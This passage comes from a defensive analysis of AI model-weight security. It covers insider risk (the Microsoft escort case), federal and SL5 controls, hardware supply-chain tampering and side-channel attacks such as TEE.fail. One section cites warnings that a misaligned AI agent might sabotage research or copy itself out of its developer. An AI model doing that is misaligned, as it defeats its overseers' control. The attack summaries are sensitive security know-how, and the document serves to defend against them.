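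The Defense Department's rule did not apply to civilian agencies. ProPublica reported that China-based engineers had also helped maintain cloud systems for the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar escort arrangement in GCC, its cloud for civilian agencies.

ProPublica quotes a NIST rule that maintenance staff who lack clearances or are not US citizens must be escorted by people who are "fully cleared, have appropriate access authorizations, and are technically qualified". ProPublica describes this as guidance for on-site work, but the wording matches MA-5(1), a maintenance control in both the NIST High and FedRAMP High baselines. The High baseline therefore already called for technically qualified escorts. Microsoft's escorts had the clearances, but many seem to have lacked the technical qualifications.

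### Why the arrangement passed review

Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the Defense Department had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. He said the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and he called escorts "the path of least resistance". A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said Crowley and another executive had dismissed objections to the plan. Crowley did not recall the discussion.

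ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted to the department in February 2025. The description of escorting came about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan. Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would provide "escorted access" when "non-screened personnel" requested access. It did not mention in the plan that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it.

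An outside assessor, Kratos, also examined Microsoft's systems. Microsoft hired and paid Kratos, as FedRAMP's process allows. A former Microsoft employee said this amounted to paying for the desired outcome. Kratos vehemently denied this and described its work as determining whether "security controls are documented accurately". Microsoft said it had demonstrated escorting to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, then reviewed and accepted the plan.

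John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, blamed the failure to ask the vendor "the perfect question". That may be too generous to the review process. A reviewer could have asked who the unscreened people were, and whether an escort could understand their commands, without guessing that the engineers were in China. A tester could have answered the second question in a short exercise by playing the engineer, sending a harmless command that did something other than what the ticket described, and seeing whether the escort noticed. MA-5(1) is a clear example of an untested control.

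Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and several members of Congress in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people connected to the company, then closed the case that August and referred the information to DISA's management.

### What Microsoft and the department changed

Microsoft said in July 2025 that it had stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems. The next month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust", a new third-party audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security. ProPublica noted that such a letter is less serious than a cure notice, which can lead to the end of a contract.

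In September the department revised its security requirements for cloud providers. According to ProPublica, the new rules allow only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems, and escorts must be "technically qualified" in the code, system or technology involved. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the escorted person, including country of origin, and record the commands executed and settings changed.

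Congress then put part of this into law in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. ProPublica reported that the act requires the department to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from accessing its cloud systems, directly or indirectly. Summaries differ on whom this covers. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even when an American supervises them, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain nations. A Chinese citizen working in California would fall under the first version but not the second, which matters for AI companies because they employ many foreign nationals in the United States.

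The rules on qualifications and logs seem the most useful of these changes for protecting weights, because they apply to every escort and every foreign engineer. A nationality rule reduces the chance that a hostile government can use its laws to pressure an engineer, but it doesn't address an engineer from a permitted country who takes a bribe, or an American who is angry with the company.

### What the High baseline requires of staff

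In the escort case, engineers in China without authorized access to the system could influence it through escorts, who had access but often could not assess the instructions they received. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Apollo Research, 2026) quotes a definition of insider risk that covers people who use their authorized access "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm US security. A loyal escort who entered a harmful command without understanding it would therefore count as an insider.

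Seven controls bear most directly on insiders, and the High baseline includes five of them.

| Control | In NIST High and FedRAMP High? | What the organization decides |
|---|---|---|
| PS-2, position risk designation | Yes | Screening criteria; how often to review designations |
| PS-3, personnel screening | Yes | When and how often to rescreen |
| PS-6, access agreements | Yes | How often to review and re-sign agreements |
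| AC-5, separation of duties | Yes | Which duties to separate |
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | What access each job needs |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | No | Which commands need two people |
| PM-12, insider threat programme | No | How to run the programme |

The three personnel controls apply even to low-impact systems. trackr.live's *PS — Personnel Security* lists all of PS-1 to PS-9 in the Low baseline, so moving from Low to High adds little to the basic duty to screen staff.

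PS-2 requires the organization to assign a risk designation to every position and set screening criteria for the people who fill it. For federal jobs, the designation determines how thorough the background investigation is. A company that rates positions by their access to customer data could give a low designation to a researcher who can read all of a model's weights. PS-3 would then require only the screening the company had chosen for low-risk staff, and PS-6 would require the researcher to sign an access agreement. The company would meet all three controls even though it had misjudged the risk of one of its most sensitive jobs.

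AC-5 is meant to stop one person from abusing a combination of powers, but it lets the company decide which duties to separate. A company could assign user accounts and audit logs to different people, yet let the same engineer both request and approve a copy of the weights. AC-6 lets people read the weights if their job requires it. Its enhancements in the High baseline require the company to log the use of privileged functions and to review privileges at an interval it chooses. This helps to catch misuse but does not stop someone with that access from taking a copy.

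AC-3(2) addresses that problem by requiring two authorized people to approve certain commands. CM-5(4) also requires two people's approval, but only for changes to the system, so a company would need AC-3(2) for an action such as exporting weights, which may not change the system. NIST suggests rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder, and warns organizations to consider the risk of delay when they may need to respond immediately to protect the public. Neither High baseline includes AC-3(2), probably because two-person approval takes time and staff, and many high-impact systems have to respond quickly.

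Two people took part in every digital escorting session, somewhat as in dual authorization, but only one of them had authorization, and that person often could not tell whether a command was safe. A second person adds protection only when they understand the request and can refuse it.

PM-12, the insider threat programme, is outside the baselines for a different reason. NIST designed the programme management (PM) controls for whole organizations, regardless of the impact level of any one system, so it does not assign them to the Low, Moderate or High baselines. FedRAMP, which certifies individual cloud services, also leaves them out. A presidential order requires insider threat programmes at organizations that handle classified information, but NIST only recommends them for others.

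Because of this omission, the High baseline doesn't make anyone clearly responsible for assembling the evidence. PM-12 gives that job to a team from several disciplines. The team may need personnel files as well as computer logs, since NIST notes that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes. The baselines require staff training on the signs of an insider threat, under AT-2(2). Training may prompt a worried colleague to speak up, but somebody then has to act on the report, as Schiller's complaint shows.

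### Where RAND puts insiders

The federal baselines require staff screening even at the lowest level. RAND doesn't address insiders until SL3, so a company could meet SL2 with weaker personnel controls than a low-impact federal system has. This is one area where the High baseline goes beyond SL2.

The High baseline still falls short of SL3, which uses copy-resistant interfaces and caps on access to limit what even a trusted employee can do. The baseline relies more on choosing trustworthy people and giving them only the access their jobs require.

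A state can also recruit an employee, extort one, or place its own candidate in a job. Defences against such operations belong mainly to SL4 and SL5, the levels designed to protect against states. The China-based engineers were exposed to such operations. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that China could put an intelligence professional into one of the support jobs or press the people already there for information. He thought a Chinese citizen would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services.

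The escort arrangement would probably have failed to meet SL3 on RAND's scale, since a single disgruntled engineer could have sent a harmful command to an escort who did not understand it. A state would have had more ways to exploit the same weakness. This judgement covers only the escort arrangement, and other safeguards in Microsoft's cloud might have limited the damage.

RAND's estimates about insiders also deserve some caution, since only two of the experts it interviewed were insider threat specialists.

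### The SL5 Standard's staff levels

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) specifies many details that the federal controls leave open. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, according to the position's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. The company must review the levels every year and whenever a position's duties or access change significantly. Since access to the weights decides the level, a company could not use PS-2 to rate a weight custodian as low-risk.

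The obligations grow with the level:

| Level | Additional vetting | Additions to the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed disclosure form | Standard nondisclosure terms; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | None stated | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel; acknowledgement of dual authorization |
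| SenL-5 | The same interviews | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

Everyone fills in the disclosure form, a "Private SF-86" modelled on the government's questionnaire for security clearances. The company checks it against sources that private employers can lawfully use. It rescreens staff every 18 months at SenL-1, falling to every 13 months at SenL-5. Rescreening happens sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring raises a concern. These intervals are much shorter than FedRAMP's old five-year interval for Top Secret clearances, but frequent checks of limited records may still miss what a single government investigation would find.

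Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lower levels to close observation of how SenL-5 staff use the most restricted systems. The draft applies PM-12 directly, so the insider threat team includes security, legal and personnel staff and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

The strictest rules apply in "Red Zones", the hardened rooms that contain the SL5 network, including the Weight Enclaves where systems may read weights directly. SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Anyone else, including a SenL-4 employee or a supplier's technician, needs a SenL-5 holder to escort them continuously and log all their activities. At least two authorized people must be present at all times.

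These visits again depend on an escort, and the draft's guidance on them does not require the escort to understand the visitor's work. A SenL-5 custodian might know the rules for handling weights but be unable to follow a technician's repairs to a cooling controller or a network switch. MA-5(1) would cover many such visits, and Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 facilities to keep most controls from existing high-security baselines, but a company that reads only the new draft could overlook MA-5(1).

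The draft requires dual authorization under AC-3(2) for operations on the weights, and at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this with an approval system or with cryptography that gives each person only part of the secret needed to proceed. The company chooses which commands need two approvals, though the draft tells it to emphasize operations on protected models and their encryption keys. If it requires two approvals for exporting a finished model but not for exporting copies saved during training, one person could still take a nearly finished model.

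### The limits of private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues call their framework the strongest approximation of a government clearance programme that is feasible for private companies, but they doubt that it is strong enough and list this question first among the draft's open problems. Companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority to vet staff well enough for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues also cite the weakness of private vetting as a reason for dual authorization, which limits the damage if a hostile person passes every check.

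The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, in a web edition that Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026, replaces the earlier doubt with two options. The first is a formal partnership with the government, which it says gives the strongest assurance but may depend on new legal authority. The second is the SenL framework, which companies can adopt on their own. The new text calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research.

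A government investigator may be able to find out that a candidate has met a foreign intelligence officer, while an employer would usually have to rely on the candidate to disclose it. But the private SenL framework is more practical in the near term because a company can start without waiting for an agency or Congress. A sensible company would probably adopt it now and treat SL5 as out of reach until the government takes part. Even government vetting would not eliminate the insider risk, since employees can become disaffected or come under pressure after they pass.

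Employment and privacy law also restrict what a company can do. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether monitoring on the scale they want is feasible in California and Illinois. They cite two California laws, one on personal data and one on background reports, and an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints. California matters most because many leading AI companies have offices there, and the draft gives San Francisco as an example of a remote office on the SL5 network. A company might have to move its custodians to another state, monitor them less, or seek a change in the law.

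The draft also lacks a standard for screening foreign nationals and staff at offices abroad to an equivalent level. A company cannot easily check addresses, employers and references in a country whose authorities will not cooperate. If it excludes everyone it cannot check, it may lose some of its best researchers. If it makes exceptions, a foreign intelligence service will have a reason to send candidates who qualify.

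### AI agents as insiders

AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human supervision, can have the same kinds of access as employees. An agent that writes and runs code may need accounts, permissions and access to research data. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a model may sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company if it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended, or if an attacker has compromised it. They class this as a distinct form of insider threat.

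Version 0.1 has no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against misaligned AI, and they expect to address the threat more directly in later versions. Technical controls do overlap. A limit on how much data can leave a Weight Enclave works the same way whether the thief is a person or a program. Under the draft, AI models also run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, and only tested and signed code is allowed inside the enclaves. AC-6 also applies to AI models, because it covers processes that act on behalf of users.

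The personnel controls are harder to apply to AI agents. An AI agent has no employment history for a company to check under PS-3, and a signed agreement under PS-6 would mean nothing. PM-12 relies partly on signs of human discontent, such as conflicts with colleagues. Apollo Research argues that existing insider-risk policies have yet to adapt to AI, and proposes evaluating models before deployment and continuously afterwards, as well as monitoring them. Evaluation before deployment would replace screening, and repeated evaluation would replace rescreening.

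The substitution has weaknesses. A company may use thousands of copies of the same model, so a fault that an evaluation misses could affect all of them at once, whereas a mistake in vetting usually lets in one person. A developer that evaluates its own model also has a conflict of interest, as does a cloud company that pays its own assessor. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on applying personnel security to AI, compares AI companies' role in funding and conducting safety research with tobacco companies' past sponsorship of most research on smoking.

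Dual authorization needs the most careful adaptation. The draft requires a SenL-5 custodian to take part in operations on the weights but does not address whether an AI agent could be the second approver. An agent should not fill that role, at least when an agent made the request, because two copies of one model may share the same fault. Requiring two humans would be safer, but they would need the time and skill to check the agent's work. If they approve code they do not understand, they will be in much the same position as the escorts who copied commands from engineers in China.

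## Hardware supply chain: equipment altered before delivery

In the escort case, the engineers worked on a system that was already running. An attacker can also start earlier, by altering the equipment before the buyer receives it. The best-documented example is American. In the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article, the head of the National Security Agency's Access and Target Development department explained how the agency did it. (SIGINT is short for signals intelligence.)

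The agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices bound for surveillance targets and diverted them to a secret location. There, staff from its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, installed "beacon implants", which would later contact the agency's covert infrastructure. They then repacked the devices and sent them on to the buyers. One implant made contact after several months, which let the agency take further control of the device and survey the network around it. The article ranked such operations among the unit's most productive, because they placed access points inside networks that are hard to enter from outside.

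The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the document in May 2014 with his book on Edward Snowden's leaks. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identified the equipment in the accompanying photograph as a Cisco router, although the article's text names no manufacturer. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* pointed out that the allegations included nothing about specific Cisco products or about interception and implant techniques. The document is therefore strong evidence that the NSA altered equipment in transit, but weak evidence about how the implants worked. Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015) reports that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama and that the company began sending equipment to false addresses.

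The evidence about other countries is less direct than the NSA article, which is an account from inside the agency that altered the equipment. The Intercept said a Bloomberg story about Chinese hardware tampering might be partly or completely wrong, but it reported on classified documents in which US agencies warned of the danger. The agencies judged China adept at corrupting the software closest to a computer's hardware while the computer is still at the factory. The documents also describe supply chain operations by German and French intelligence. An intelligence assessment is a good reason to take a threat seriously, but it doesn't establish that anyone altered a particular machine.

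None of these documents concerns AI hardware, but they help place the attack on RAND's scale. The NSA described interception as productive, repeated work, which sounds more like the standard operations of OC4 than the rare, top-priority ones of OC5. If that judgement is right, a company aiming for SL4 already has to plan for altered equipment.

### From chip design to data centre

An AI company's most sensitive equipment is the accelerator, the specialised chip (often a graphics processing unit, or GPU) used to train and run models, because the weights must be on it in readable form while the model is running. The table lists the main SP 800-53 controls at each stage from the accelerator's design to its use. The last column is a judgement about what an assessor would probably accept.

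| Stage | Control | In NIST High? | Evidence that would probably be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | SA-21, developer screening | Yes | The supplier's statement of how it screens engineers |
| Design | SA-17, security architecture | Yes | The supplier's design documents |
| Manufacture | SR-6, supplier reviews | Yes | A completed review of the supplier's ownership and processes |
| Manufacture | SR-9(1), anti-tamper measures throughout the life cycle | Yes | The supplier's description of its measures |
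| Shipping | SR-3, supply chain controls | Yes | A plan and custody records |
| Delivery | SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance | No | None required |
| Delivery | SR-11, component authenticity | Yes | An anti-counterfeit policy; purchase from an authorized seller |
| Use | SR-9, tamper protection | Yes | A written programme; seals or sensors |
| Use | SR-10, inspection | Yes | A log of inspections |

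The High baseline looks fairly complete in this table, but most of its supply chain controls also apply to low-impact systems. Of the 27 controls and enhancements in the supply chain family, NIST puts 11 in the Low baseline and 14 in High. The three additions are SR-6, SR-9 and SR-9(1). FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* lists the same 14 for Class D and sets no parameter values for supplier reviews, inspections or authenticity checks.

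SA-21 requires developer screening but lets the organization choose which developers to screen. In the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, screening may cover clearances, citizenship and nationality, and includes a list of everyone authorized to work on the product. A cloud provider would struggle to get such a list from a large chip company, but it could screen a small software contractor and leave the chip company out.

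Protection during shipping, the stage at which the NSA intercepted equipment, depends on SR-3. NIST has folded a separate enhancement for trusted shipping and warehousing, found in an earlier version of the catalogue, into SR-3, which lets each organization choose its own safeguards. FedRAMP's guidance is a little more specific and requires providers to document the custody of devices, including replacements, before the devices enter the system. These records would help if a box went missing for a week, but they would help less against a careful interceptor because they would still show that the carrier collected the box and delivered it.

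The catalogue has controls that address interception more directly. SR-4(3) requires an organization to validate that a component is genuine and unaltered. SR-7 requires it to protect information about its supply chain, which is roughly what Cisco did when it used false addresses. Neither control is in any NIST baseline or FedRAMP class.

Assessors tend to ask about documents first. trackr.live's *SR — Supply Chain Risk Management*, an unofficial guide, lists "Where's your supplier list" as the first question about the supply chain plan. For SR-3, it describes an assessor looking for documented controls that trace back to that plan. FedRAMP requires a provider seeking Class D to supply an independent assessment completed within the previous three months. This keeps the evidence recent, but even a recent supplier list is little help in determining what is inside a server.

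### What SP 800-161 adds

NIST has a separate publication on supply chains, SP 800-161, whose current revision dates from 2022, with an update in 2024. It is guidance for managing cybersecurity risk from suppliers, and it builds on the same controls. myctrl.tools' *SR — Supply Chain Risk Management* lists 18 controls in its supply chain family. Six of them are not in the High baseline:

- a diverse supply base, SR-3(1)
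- passing requirements down to subcontractors, SR-3(3)
- provenance, SR-4
- protecting information about the supply chain, SR-7
- scanning for counterfeits, SR-11(3)
- a supplier inventory, SR-13, which is not in SP 800-53 at all

SR-3(3) matters a good deal for chips because the company that sells an accelerator may rely on other firms to manufacture and package it, and a requirement that applied only to the seller would not cover those firms.

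For ten controls in the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues mainly say to apply SP 800-161, sometimes with a few added details. For SR-10, they call for inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing. For SR-11, they recommend lists of approved bidders and manufacturers. These steps go well beyond a written policy, but general guidance on suppliers may not be strong enough against the attacker the SL5 Standard describes, a state willing to spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

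### Why checks on suppliers miss a change in the chip

A counterfeit check establishes whether a part comes from the company whose name is on it. A part can pass this check and still be compromised if a hostile engineer at the chip company changes the design, or if someone at the factory alters the chip during production. Such a part has the correct markings and paperwork, and it arrives through the authorized seller.

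Supplier reviews under SR-6 can't rule out that someone inside a well-run company has made a small change to one circuit. Reviewers look at matters such as foreign ownership, the supplier's documented processes, and how well the supplier assesses its own contractors. This may help a buyer avoid a badly run company or one under a hostile government's influence.

Physical inspection finds added components more easily than changes inside a chip. An X-ray may reveal an extra component on a circuit board if the inspector has a clean board for comparison. A change among a chip's billions of transistors is far harder to see, and comparing chips won't reveal it if every chip from the factory has the same change. Ordinary performance tests may also miss it, because the attacker can design the circuit to stay inactive until it receives a particular signal. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a hardware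 backdoor installed during manufacturing can bypass every other security mechanism.

The SL5 Standard adds SR-5(2), under which the buyer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the chip blocks other parts of the machine from accessing its memory, can prove its identity, and rejects unsigned firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware). Sampling is a sensible way to find a weakness that every chip shares, but a poor way to find a few altered chips. Suppose someone intercepts an order of 10,000 accelerators and alters 10. A buyer that tests 100 at random has about a 90 percent chance of picking none of the altered ones. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one, it would need to test about 2,600, and the tests would still have to reveal the alteration.

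Since detection is so uncertain, it makes sense to limit what an altered device can do. The NSA's beacons were useful only because they could send signals back to the agency. In its notes on SC-7(10), FedRAMP High's control on preventing exfiltration, NIST suggests monitoring systems for this kind of beaconing. A beacon that stays silent for months and then sends a brief signal could still be hard to notice in the traffic of a busy cloud service.

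The SL5 Standard goes further by prohibiting any connection between the SL5 network and outside networks, so such a beacon would have no ordinary route to the attacker. Implants that don't need to communicate with the outside would still be a threat. For example, an altered chip could corrupt a training run or disable a safeguard that stops an insider from copying the weights.

### Security features inside the accelerator

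Confidential computing, which RAND includes at SL4, keeps the weights in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE) while a model is running. The hardware protects the TEE even from the operating system and the cloud provider's management tools. The data's owner can check remotely that the TEE is genuine before sending anything to it.

The SL5 Standard requires features of this kind in the accelerator itself. They protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, meaning the server that contains the accelerator and its general-purpose processor, the CPU. A typical job would go as follows:

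1. When the accelerator starts, it checks that its firmware has the manufacturer's signature and rejects any that does not, even if the attacker has full control of the host (SI-7(9) and SI-7(10)).
2. It records what it has loaded and signs the record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The host cannot read this key (SC-28(3)). The hardware that holds the key and performs these first checks is called the root of trust, because all the later checks depend on it.
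3. The owner of the weights examines the signed record, a step called remote attestation, and sends the encrypted weights only if the record is correct (IA-3). Accelerators that work together check one another in the same way.
4. The accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory and only then decrypts the weights (SC-49). The host cannot override the block.
5. During the computation, the accelerator runs only code with an approved signature (SI-7(15)) and encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators (SC-8(1)).
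6. It encrypts its output before it lets the host read that memory again.

Under SR-9, the accelerator also needs protection against physical tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data. If it detects an attempt, it may erase its secrets.

The High baseline includes about half of these controls, including IA-3, SC-8(1), SI-7(15) and SR-9, but omits SC-28(3), SC-49, SI-7(9) and SI-7(10). The omissions are serious because the other features depend on the missing controls. Thiergart and colleagues explain that an attacker who can change the firmware can switch off memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths.

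The selected controls also leave some parameters open. A provider could apply IA-3 to staff laptops but not to accelerators. Under SC-8(1), it could encrypt traffic between its buildings but not the links between chips in a rack.

These features would be quite effective against interception in transit. If someone replaced the firmware on the way to the data centre, the accelerator would not start or would fail attestation. A device attached to the link between two chips would pick up only encrypted data. The features do much less against a change made in the factory. An altered chip would have a genuine key and could produce a valid attestation. A chip running malicious firmware signed with the manufacturer's key could also produce one.

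Signed code is also vulnerable to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. A model's computation consists of many small operations. Even if each one is harmless and properly signed, a compromised host could run them in a sequence that leaks the weights piece by piece. To defend against this, the firmware could accept only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Another possible defence is to fuse many operations into larger units and verify that no combination of these units can leak data.

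### What current and newer chips offer

Commercial accelerators support confidential computing, but not in the form the SL5 Standard requires. Thiergart and colleagues found that memory isolation and code verification in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the CPU, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection may also gain access to the accelerator's memory. They also note that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The vendors therefore do not promise to protect the weights from someone with physical access to the machine, such as a thief inside the data centre or an intelligence service that opened the machine in transit.

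NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin, closes part of the gap. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts all its internal connections, including the NVLink connections between GPUs. NVIDIA calls it the first TEE to cover a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the system runs at close to normal speed and that customers don't need to change their code. If the claims hold up, customers would have much less reason to leave the protection off, and the encrypted links would meet an important part of SC-8(1).

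A protected environment that spans CPUs and GPUs may still rely on the CPU to keep the host out of the accelerator's memory. It therefore may not meet SC-49 in the SL5 Standard, which requires the accelerator to do this alone. Encryption between chips also does not protect the chips themselves from tampering.

Attestation is also harder at this scale because the customer has to verify a rack of components instead of one chip. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) includes a June talk by NVIDIA that lists attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single trusted system among the challenges. On this evidence, Vera Rubin is clearly better than Blackwell but probably still falls short of the SL5 Standard.

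### Few suppliers and long lead times

One objection to these requirements is that an AI company doesn't design most of the chips it buys. Few companies make accelerators for frontier models, so a dissatisfied buyer can't easily go elsewhere. Security features also take years to develop and must be in the design before tapeout, when the chip company sends the finished design to the factory. A company that decides in 2028 that it needs SC-49 can't add it to the accelerators it already owns.

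Government help is limited too. The Trusted Foundry programme gives the government access to chip manufacturers it has vetted, but private companies can use it only under a government contract. Thiergart and colleagues expect it to be useful for "some components", which suggests they do not see it as a source of accelerators.

To deal with lead time, they mainly want AI companies to start early and approach chip makers while the architecture is still open. They also want companies to write the security features into purchase contracts under SA-4 and reserve the right to test chips before accepting them. Where there are too few suppliers to diversify, companies should reduce the risk in other ways. When a company cannot trust a critical component at all, it can build its own under SA-20, though few companies could do this for an accelerator. Fused operations need no cooperation from the chip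 maker, but they may complicate the company's own software.

This is a reasonable plan for a company that buys enough chips to influence a supplier. Smaller buyers would probably have to accept whatever the large ones negotiate. Governments could also add pressure. *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026), a NIST report, recommends procurement requirements, pilot programmes and public-private partnerships to reduce the economic barriers to secure chips whose origin buyers can verify. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and chip makers are probably already designing the accelerators that will be on sale then.

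## Side channels: reading secrets from protected processors

An accelerator that arrives unaltered and runs only approved code can still leak secrets. Every computation takes time, draws power and gives off electromagnetic fields, all of which can vary slightly with the data. A side channel is an effect of this kind from which an attacker can infer secret data without breaking into the software that handles it. Researchers began using side channels in the 1990s to recover cryptographic keys from devices such as smart cards, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026).

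| Side channel | What the attacker observes | Where the attacker usually has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Electromagnetic fields around the chip and its wiring | At the chip with a probe, or nearby with an antenna |
| Power | Small changes in the current that the chip draws | At the machine or its power supply |
| Timing and memory access | How long operations take and which parts of memory a program uses | Often only in other software on the same machine |
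| Memory bus | Encrypted data passing between the processor and its memory | Inside the server, with added hardware |

An attacker could use a side channel to read the weights themselves or a key that protects them. Reading the key is much easier, because a frontier model occupies terabytes and an encryption key is often only 256 bits long. At 1,000 bits a second, a side channel would take about a quarter of a second to leak the key and about 250 years to leak one terabyte of weights.

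### TEE.fail: attestation keys for under $1,000

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, that defeated confidential computing on servers with DDR5 memory. In tests on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the attack worked against Intel's two protection systems, SGX and TDX, and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

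The attackers needed control of the operating system and physical access to the server, to place a device between the processor and a memory module. A dishonest cloud operator or data centre technician is therefore a more likely attacker than a remote hacker. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

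The device could see only encrypted data, but Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognize repetitions and, in some computations, work out the secret from them. Intel's older design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server design protects up to a terabyte.

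On the Intel machine, the researchers recovered a key that underlies remote attestation, which let them sign false reports for a machine that had no protection. The Intel machine had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status, so a customer who insisted on current patches would have been no safer. On the AMD machine, they recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from attacks by other software.

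The consequences also reached GPUs. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a genuine NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, so the user had no assurance that this GPU would do the work. The researchers then ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, without any protection while still passing NVIDIA's check.

They did not report stealing any model weights. But a thief with a forged attestation might not need to extract them, because an owner who relied on the attestation would send the weights and the means to decrypt them. Thiergart and colleagues propose an accelerator design that should better resist this attack, because data stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. If the owner encrypts the weights for one accelerator, a thief without that accelerator's secret key could do little with a borrowed attestation.

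### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected platforms as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on another attack that requires access to the motherboard.

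The vendors' exclusion is fair, because they designed these products for data centres where the operator keeps intruders away from the machines. Many of the services that Chuang and colleagues broke had instead used the technology to avoid having to trust the operator. But the exclusion also means that a company can't treat confidential computing as a substitute for guards and locked cages. It can't wait for a patch either, since Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors.

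Chuang and colleagues suggest sending secrets only to processors that the owner knows are in a secure place. An AI developer with its own data centres could do this fairly easily by keeping a list of its machines. It is harder when the developer installs a model on a customer's premises, an environment RAND includes in its analysis, because the customer controls the building and can open the server.

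### Attacks that need only software

An attacker who controls the host software can exploit timing and memory access without touching the machine. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the host could reconstruct a user's prompt to a language model running in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. The attack used a single recording of which parts of memory the model's software accessed as it split the text into tokens.

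That attack reveals what users ask a model, which is serious for a hospital or law firm, but it does not reveal the weights. It is still relevant to weight security because most deployments exclude this kind of leak from the threats they cover, according to Hornetz and colleagues. That leaves application developers to deal with such leaks, and they have few practical tools for finding them. In its *TDXRay* notice, AMD says the techniques are known and out of scope for its products, and recommends constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on the secret data.

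Some older evidence suggests that leaks from protected environments can expose model weights. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing ciphertext, the same general type of leak as in TEE.fail.

### How much emissions reveal about weights

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest published results on accelerators. They were the first to recover weights from Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that do most of the arithmetic in large models. They attacked a two-layer network of a type used mainly for images, running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. They held a probe close to the exposed chip and chose the network's inputs to make each weight easier to isolate. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer with at most a few hundred thousand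 measurements on average, whereas an earlier attack on simpler GPU units had needed millions.

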